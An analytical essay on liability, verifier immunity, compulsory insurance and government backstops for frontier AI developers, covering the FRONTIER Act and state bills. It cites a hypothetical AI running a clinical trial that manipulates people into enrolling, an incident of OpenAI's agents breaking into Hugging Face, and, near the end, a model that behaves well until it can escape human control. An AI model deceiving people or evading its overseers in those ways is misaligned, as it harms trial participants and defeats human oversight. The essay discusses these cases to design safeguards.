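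California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have offered a stronger reward by shielding developers from tort liability (liability for harm to others) if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general. The bill failed in this legislative session. Ohio legislators have proposed their own bill on verifiers, H.B. 628, and Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

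California passed SB 53, which relies on disclosure. The largest frontier developers must publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, but they don't have to hire an auditor. The state therefore learns mostly what developers choose to write and what they recognise as an incident. Illinois and New York legislators have also considered requiring outside audits, which could show whether developers' accounts are true. Requiring audits still wouldn't settle who picks the auditor, or whether the auditor can judge the framework itself in addition to the developer's compliance with it.

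The FRONTIER Act could displace much of this state law. As introduced, it would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. States could still enforce general laws and protect children from harmful AI. Connecticut's pilot might also survive, because it offers companies a benefit instead of imposing a duty.

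This was a retreat from the June draft, which would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes AI audits, praised the narrower wording and the "strong auditing provisions". The advocacy group ARI was less satisfied and titled its response *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

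The sponsors retreated further on November 19, when Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text was not yet public. The revision would make the federal rules a minimum, which is safer if licensed verifiers are lenient, because a state could then require something better. It would also give developers less reason to support the bill, since many want a single national rulebook.

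The bill has not come close to passing. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and no further action as of early September. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### How a safe harbour can make a developer less careful

A safe harbour gives a developer a strong reason to earn a certificate, but it can remove the reason to do anything more. Weil makes this objection to SB 813. Whether the objection is right depends on how much the developer would stand to lose from lawsuits without the safe harbour.

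Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $100 million. To get a certificate, it must adopt a safeguard that costs $10 million a year and reduces the expected harm by $30 million. A newer safeguard costs $5 million and reduces the expected harm by $40 million, but the verifier hasn't yet added it to the requirements. A developer that adopted both would reduce the expected harm to $30 million.

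The table compares a developer that could pay the full $10 billion with one that has only $1.2 billion. It assumes that a developer without a certificate would always have to pay for the harm it caused, up to the amount it had.

| What a certificate earns | Developer with $10 billion | Developer with $1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No legal protection | Adopts both; expected harm $30 million | Adopts neither; expected harm $100 million |
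| A 50% chance of defeating a lawsuit | Adopts both; expected harm $30 million | Adopts neither; expected harm $100 million |
| Complete immunity | Adopts only the required one; expected harm $70 million | Adopts only the required one; expected harm $70 million |

Complete immunity makes the richer developer much more dangerous. Once it has its certificate, it can't lose a lawsuit, so it won't spend even $5 million on the better safeguard. The poorer developer becomes safer because it now buys the certificate. Without one, it expects to pay only $12 million a year in damages, too little to justify either safeguard. With immunity, it can avoid all those damages for $10 million. But its victims would then get nothing after an accident, instead of sharing $1.2 billion.

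The middle row is closer to what Connecticut has done. Partial protection leaves the richer developer with enough at stake to adopt both safeguards, but in this example the protection isn't valuable enough to change what the poorer developer does.

Supporters of safe harbours can reply that a good verifier would soon require the newer safeguard. That would solve the problem in this example, but a verifier competing for clients has little reason to make its certificate more expensive. The two objections reinforce each other, because a lenient verifier does more damage when its certificate also blocks lawsuits that might have made up for its leniency.

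Ball's proposal protects developers from liability only when customers misuse their models. A developer could still be liable for what its own agents do, such as the actions of OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face. But it would have less reason to invest in new ways of stopping criminals from using its models.

### Who pays when the verifier is wrong?

The French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) shows what can happen when a certified company is both dangerous and insolvent. PIP sold implants to hundreds of thousands of women worldwide. It filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. European law required an outside body to approve PIP's quality system, so PIP hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. TÜV's inspectors visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and PIP hid the industrial silicone from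 them.

French health inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, and PIP went bankrupt the same year. Its liability insurance covered only women treated in France. The European Union's highest court ruled in 2020 that EU anti-discrimination rules did not forbid this limit. With little to collect from PIP or its insurer, thousands of women sued TÜV.

The same court had ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the implants or examine the company's business records, unless something suggested that the products broke the rules. Whether a careless certifier had to compensate patients depended on national law. Germany's highest civil court rejected one woman's claim later that year, while an appeal court in Paris found in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent. TÜV maintained that it too was a victim of the fraud. Women with the same implants and the same certifier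 had different chances of compensation depending on the country, and some waited more than a decade.

The FRONTIER Act would settle the question in the verifier's favour by making a licensed verifier immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed. The only exception is for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, which the victim would have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence". The negligence that the Paris court found would not be enough. A company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack couldn't sue even a verifier that had deliberately lied, because the exception doesn't cover financial losses. The verifier could lose its licence for lying, but the fines in this part of the bill apply only to developers. The summary from Trahan's office doesn't mention the immunity.

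A practical argument for protecting verifiers from liability is that a firm with $30 million of assets might refuse to assess a model that could do $1 trillion of harm if one mistake could bankrupt the firm. In 2010, the rating agencies successfully refused to accept much smaller liabilities. If no verifier applied for a licence, the duty to hire one would never take effect.

Removing the immunity would not help victims much either. Suppose a catastrophe does $100 billion of harm and the developer can pay $40 billion. A verifier with $30 million could cover only 0.05% of the remaining $60 billion. Liability would also do little to deter leniency, because the verifier is judgment-proof, like many of the developers it might assess. If a lenient report adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and the verifier would lose all $30 million in one, its expected loss is $300,000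 a year. That is much less than the $5 million it gained in the earlier example by keeping its client.

Developers would remain liable under the FRONTIER Act, so victims could still sue them under state law. The verifier's reports might help victims, because the bill doesn't make the reports privileged and a court could order a developer to hand them over. In October a House Democrat proposed making it easier for victims to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. But the FRONTIER Act doesn't require a developer to hold any insurance or assets to pay such claims. If a very large developer went bankrupt after a catastrophe, its victims would be in much the same position as the women with PIP implants, except that most of the developer's victims could not sue the verifier.

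## Compulsory insurance for frontier developers

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that wrongly passed a dangerous model might lose its licence, but it wouldn't have to pay for the harm. Weil would require every frontier developer to carry a minimum amount of liability insurance and would give the verifier's job to the insurer, which would have to pay. Before agreeing a price, the insurer would assess the developer's safety itself or hire specialists to do it. Weil argues that Congress could do this by amending the bill, since it already provides for licensed verifiers and federal oversight.

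### How Weil's plan would work

A policy would last one year and cover everything a developer does, not just one model. The insurer would base the premium on facts it can learn before any loss, such as the computing power used in training and the models' results in safety tests. It would charge more where the evidence was unclear, so a developer could lower its premium by giving the insurer more information.

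Ordinary updates to a model would not need a new assessment. But the insurer would reassess a developer if it began a new frontier training run, or if its model turned out to have abilities that the last assessment hadn't covered. It would also reassess a developer that released a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because anyone can then run or alter the model.

One-year policies are a poor fit for released weights, because somebody could use a model released in 2027 to carry out an attack in 2030. Some liability policies pay only for claims that arrive during the policy year, so the 2027 insurer could collect a premium for the release and owe nothing for the attack. Lawmakers would have to specify which year's insurer pays. Otherwise, the insurer that approved the release would have little reason to worry about later attacks.

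Unlike California's failed SB 813, the plan gives developers no immunity. A developer would remain liable for all the harm it caused and would bear part of each insured loss itself.

Weil thinks the government's part would be simple. It would set the minimum cover and check insurers' capital and conduct, without having to judge which models are safe. State regulators already do these checks, but setting the minimum is harder. In an earlier essay, *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil wrote that regulators would have to estimate the most harm a particular system was likely to do, which would probably require advances in the science of testing models.

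Weil also concedes that premiums would barely reflect the most extreme risks. Suppose the law requires $2 billion of cover, and a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing $2 billion of harm. If we ignore the part the developer bears itself, the fair premium is $40 million a year. If there is also a 0.1% chance each year of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm to the public rises by $1 billion a year. But the insurer can't lose more than $2 billion, so the fair premium rises by only $2 million.

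Weil would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. He would also keep direct government oversight of the risks that premiums leave out. Disclosure would let outsiders compare insurers' assessments. Liability for false assessments may achieve less, because it is hard to prove that a forecast was false, as Fitch argued about credit ratings.

### When insurance makes a company more careful

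Trout offers a way to predict whether an insurer's efforts will outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. Trout works for AIUC but did the research before joining, and AIUC did not fund it.

Trout first considers why uninsured companies take too little care. A developer may be unable to pay for the harm it causes, but Trout thinks other problems matter more in frontier AI. One is that safety research also helps competitors that didn't pay for it. Suppose a $100 million project would save each of five developers $40 million in expected losses. No developer would fund it alone, but an insurer that covered all five would, because it would save $200 million.

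Overconfidence is another problem. If several developers estimate the danger of a new kind of model, the one most willing to go ahead will often be the one that underestimated it most. Developers may also expect the government to rescue them after a disaster. An insurer isn't competing to release the next model, and it must by law hold capital for rare losses.

Trout finds that these problems are worst for catastrophes that hurt people who aren't customers, because market pressure does less to prevent those than to prevent harm to customers.

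Whether insurers would work to make developers safer depends partly on the structure of the market. Insurers try hardest when they have a few large policies, and industry insiders told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get far more attention. Specialist insurers tend to do better than general ones at reducing risk, and mutuals do better still because their policyholders share the savings. Competition can reduce an insurer's effort because, after the insurer pays to make a customer safer, a rival can win that customer the next year with a lower price.

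The liability rule also matters, because under strict liability an insurer has less to gain from hiring lawyers instead of preventing accidents. Trout cites the laws of the 1910s that made American employers responsible for workplace injuries, after which insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. This fits the theory, but better machinery also contributed, so we can't tell how much of the fall was due to insurers.

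### A broad mandate or a narrow one

Trout compares two ways a legislature might require AI insurance, and expects the first to do little good.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have cover | Many developers and deployers | A few frontier developers |
| What it covers | Many kinds of harm, mostly small | Named catastrophes, which the insurer can't exclude |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
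| Who may provide it | Almost any insurer, including the developer's own | Only financially strong insurers; no pure captives |

Under the broad mandate, insurers would compete for a new market, set rough prices and wait to learn more from claims. They would exclude catastrophes if the law allowed it. The richest developers would use captive insurers that covered nobody else, so no outsider would check those developers.

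Under the narrow mandate, the main problem would be finding insurers willing to sell the cover. Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that a few might offer hundreds of millions of dollars of cover, at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the limit, compared with typical rates of 0.05% to 0.5% for cyber policies. At 6% to 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, which the leading developers could afford. But Trout expects that almost no insurer would offer much more than $500 million.

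Trout would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, as nuclear operators did with NEIL. If they didn't, the government could force insurers into a joint underwriting association, a pool that sells cover the ordinary market won't provide. The mutual would be cheaper because it would return any surplus to its members. Federal law exempts much of the insurance business from antitrust rules, but the exemption doesn't cover boycotts, so the mutual could not arbitrarily shut out a competitor.

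For the richest developers, the purpose of this cover would be to give an outside insurer a reason to inspect them. It would add little money for victims, since Alphabet could easily pay $2 billion without insurance. It would also reduce what Alphabet itself would lose in an accident. If the inspections were poor, Alphabet would have slightly less incentive to prevent accidents and the public would gain nothing.

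Weil expects competition among insurers to produce accurate prices, while Trout expects it to make them neglect prevention. Weil is probably right about frequent claims, such as those from car crashes. For catastrophes, the record of the bond guarantors before 2008 supports Trout's view, because the guarantors could underprice a rare risk for years before they had to pay.

### Paying for disasters that nearly happened

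Neither plan would make a developer pay for most of a $1 trillion disaster. Weil would charge developers for such risks in advance through punitive damages, which a court adds to a victim's compensation to punish or deter. In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates people into joining. Some of them suffer terrible side effects and sue. Their injuries are limited, but the case shows that the developer released a system that would deceive people, and a similar system might have waited until it could do far more harm.

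The earlier example of a break-in shows how large these damages would have to be. A break-in usually does $1 million of harm, but about one time in 1,000 does $1 trillion. The developer has $50 billion, so $950 billion of the harm from a disaster would go unpaid. If a court divided that sum among the roughly 1,000 near misses expected for each disaster, it would add about $950 million to each award. The developer would then expect to pay about $1 billion per break-in, the same as the expected harm, so it would buy the $200 million precautions it had rejected.

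This works only if there are enough near misses to divide the bill among:

| Near misses for each disaster | Punitive damages needed in each | Share of the disaster's cost the developer expects to bear |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $950 million | 100% |
| 100 | $9.5 billion | 100% |
| 10 | $95 billion, but it has only $50 billion | 55% |
| 1 | $950 billion, but it has only $50 billion | 10% |
| None | No lawsuit is possible | 5% |

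Weil accepts this limit and acknowledges that courts would need better ways to estimate how likely a disaster had been. If the true chance of disaster were one in 10,000, the right award would be about $95 million instead of $950 million, and neither side's experts could easily prove which figure was correct.

American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages of more than nine times the victim's compensation will rarely be acceptable, and $950 million is 950 times the harm in this example. Judges can consider harm that nearly happened, but they may be unwilling to count a disaster that would mostly have harmed people who aren't part of the case. A legislature might have to create a separate penalty.

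Large punitive awards would at least give victims a reason to sue. Hugging Face had little to gain from suing OpenAI over a modest loss, but a company that might win $950 million would probably reconsider. The awards would also make insurance harder to sell. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose authors include both Weil and Trout, notes that limiting or banning punitive damages would make AI liability more insurable, but that scholars disagree about whether this would be better for society.

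### Making developers pay for one another

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) argues that frontier developers should be collectively liable for catastrophic damage, partly so that they monitor one another. Weil supports a version in which every developer owes a share of the damages from any catastrophe that one of them causes.

Suppose a catastrophe does $100 billion of harm, and the developer responsible can pay $40 billion, including its insurance. Four other developers split the remaining $60 billion, paying $15 billion each, so each has a strong financial reason to care about its competitors' safety. The careless developer loses everything before the others pay anything, so sharing the remaining cost does not make it any less careful. In the American nuclear pool, by contrast, the careless owner pays the same share as everyone else.

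But developers could do little to act on this incentive unless they could inspect one another, as reactor owners now do through INPO. One developer's carelessness could also bankrupt the careful ones. And shared liability doesn't raise enough money for the largest disasters. If five developers had $40 billion each, together they could pay $200 billion, or a fifth of a $1 trillion loss.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would spread liability among fewer parties. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, including cases where a developer's models caused at least 100 deaths within a year, even if the deaths occurred one at a time. If several developers helped build the model, each would be liable for all the harm. Developers that did not help build it would owe nothing, and developers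 could not use contracts to pass the cost on to businesses that used the model.

This would give insurers the clear liability rule that Trout wants, but the bill doesn't require insurance. If a developer built a model alone and then went bankrupt, victims would still have a claim they couldn't collect. Strict liability and compulsory insurance would work better together than separately.

### How a government backstop can weaken care

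Only a government has enough money to cover losses beyond what developers and insurers can pay. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* sketches a pool in which private money pays first and the government pays the rest. The private money could come from a mutual insurer owned by developers, as well as from catastrophe bonds. Investors in a catastrophe bond put money into a trust and receive high interest, but lose some or all of the money if a specified disaster happens.

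AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes that developers sponsor these bonds. Because the money is already in the trust, the investors can't default as a guarantor might. But the bonds are expensive because every dollar of cover ties up a dollar of capital. They provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market. Investors would also need somebody to assess the developer first, so the bonds can't replace inspection.

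A good argument for agreeing on a government backstop in advance is that the government would probably help victims and important companies after a catastrophe anyway. If it commits beforehand, it can ask for premiums, better security and more disclosure in return. It could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of dangerous capabilities, which no private evaluator could produce. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered backstop and introduce it in stages, starting with a national database of AI incidents so that insurers have some data on losses.

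A backstop can also make catastrophes more likely. Suppose a developer has $60 billion and a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. A safeguard costing $250 million a year would halve that chance. Without a backstop, the developer buys the safeguard because it reduces its expected annual loss by $300 million. Now suppose the government promises, free of charge, to pay everything above $20 billion. The safeguard then saves the developer and its insurers only $100 million a year, so they drop it. Victims would be paid in full, but the annual chance of a catastrophe would be 1% instead of 0.5%.

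A premium that reflected the risk would solve this. For the top $80 billion, the government would charge $800 million a year without the safeguard and $400 million with it. The safeguard would then save the developer $500 million, including the $100 million saved on the private layer. With a flat premium, however high, the safeguard would save the developer nothing on the government's layer.

To charge such a premium, the government would have to know whether the safeguard worked, and private insurers were supposed to supply that expertise. It could instead charge four times whatever private insurers charged for the first $20 billion. In this example that gives exactly the right premium, but only because every catastrophe uses up both layers. If a safeguard prevented small accidents but not large ones, the government would lower its premium even though its own risk hadn't changed.

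The American terrorism backstop shows that this danger is real. Insurers paid out $32.5 billion after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and then withdrew so much cover that some construction projects stopped, because banks would not lend without it. The federal backstop that followed brought insurers back, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes it as a straight subsidy and cites evidence that it has created moral hazard.

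### Could insurers price the risk honestly?

Schwarcz and Wolff, among others, doubt that insurers can price a fast-changing risk with so little history. Weil replies that insurers need only a price at which they are willing to offer cover, and that they covered satellite launches before they had any record of such losses.

Trout has a more telling example from nuclear power. A 1981 study calculated from insurers' premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in every 400 years of operation. A 1975 government report had estimated once in every 20,000 years. In 1992 a review of actual accidents found that the insurers had been closer. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979, after the government report but before the study of premiums. Insurers also charge extra when they are unsure, which makes them look like good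 forecasters whenever everyone else is too optimistic.

Insurers handled terrorism much worse. Before 2001, American insurers usually included it in commercial policies at no extra cost. Afterwards, Chicago's O'Hare Airport had to pay more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. Trout concludes that insurers do fairly well with dangers they recognise but can't measure, and badly with dangers they haven't considered. A law that named the catastrophes to be covered would at least make insurers consider them.

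This answers the claim that insurers couldn't set any sensible price, but it doesn't show that they could tell a careful developer from a careless one. Cyber insurers found that much harder than charging enough overall.

Insurers might also knowingly charge too little to win customers, hoping that no catastrophe happens while the policy is in force. Trout would accept only insurers with a strong financial rating, but AIG kept a double-A rating until the day before its rescue. A single mutual would solve this problem better, because developers could not buy insurance elsewhere and the mutual would not need to underprice to win them.

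However, a single mutual could make the same mistake about every developer at once. Trout replies that no one member would control its board. That protects the mutual from one reckless member, but not from a mistake all the members share, such as too much faith in a popular safety technique. Weil's disclosure rule would help, because outside researchers could look for errors in the mutual's assessments. Reinsurers that took on part of the risk would also have a reason to check them. But researchers and reinsurers would probably rely on the same few tests, so this is still a serious objection.

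Some critics fear that insurers would lobby to reduce their customers' liability. Trout cites a study of the changes to American injury law in the 1970s and 1980s that found surprisingly little sign of insurers' influence, and notes that lawyers for injured people lobby against such changes. Frontier developers are also rich enough to lobby for themselves, so insurers' lobbying might not add much.

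Trout points out that under a negligence rule, courts often compare a company with the rest of its industry, so an insurer that covered the whole industry could reduce claims by discouraging any member from raising the standard of care. Strict liability would remove this incentive, which is a good reason not to adopt Trout's single insurer without it.

### What insurance can't replace

A government might also decide that insurers had the problem under control and never develop the expertise to regulate AI itself, a concern Trout calls very warranted. Private and public rules can support each other, as when car insurers lobbied for compulsory airbags, but this depends on having a government able to act on what insurers learn. Nuclear insurers, for example, work alongside a regulator that can close a plant. If Congress added Weil's plan to the FRONTIER Act, the government would keep the power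 to stop a dangerous model, whereas under an insurance requirement alone nobody would have that power and an insurer could only cancel the policy.

The hardest objection concerns disasters from which society doesn't recover. Weil acknowledges that nobody can sue after human extinction, and that courts might not function after a somewhat smaller catastrophe. Neither insurance nor a government backstop can deter a developer in these cases, because nobody would ever collect the payment.

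Weil replies that the same precautions often prevent both small and large disasters. A developer that improved containment to avoid another break-in like the one at Hugging Face would also make it harder for a more dangerous model to escape. This argument is convincing for security and containment, where weak safeguards are likely to cause smaller accidents first. It is much less convincing for a model that behaves well until it has a chance to escape human control, because such a model would produce no claims or near misses before then. An insurer could look for signs of this in tests, but it would have almost no financial reason to, as in the example where $1 billion of expected harm added only $2 million to the premium. If near misses turn out to be unlikely, Weil suggests that governments may have to approve AI models before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines.
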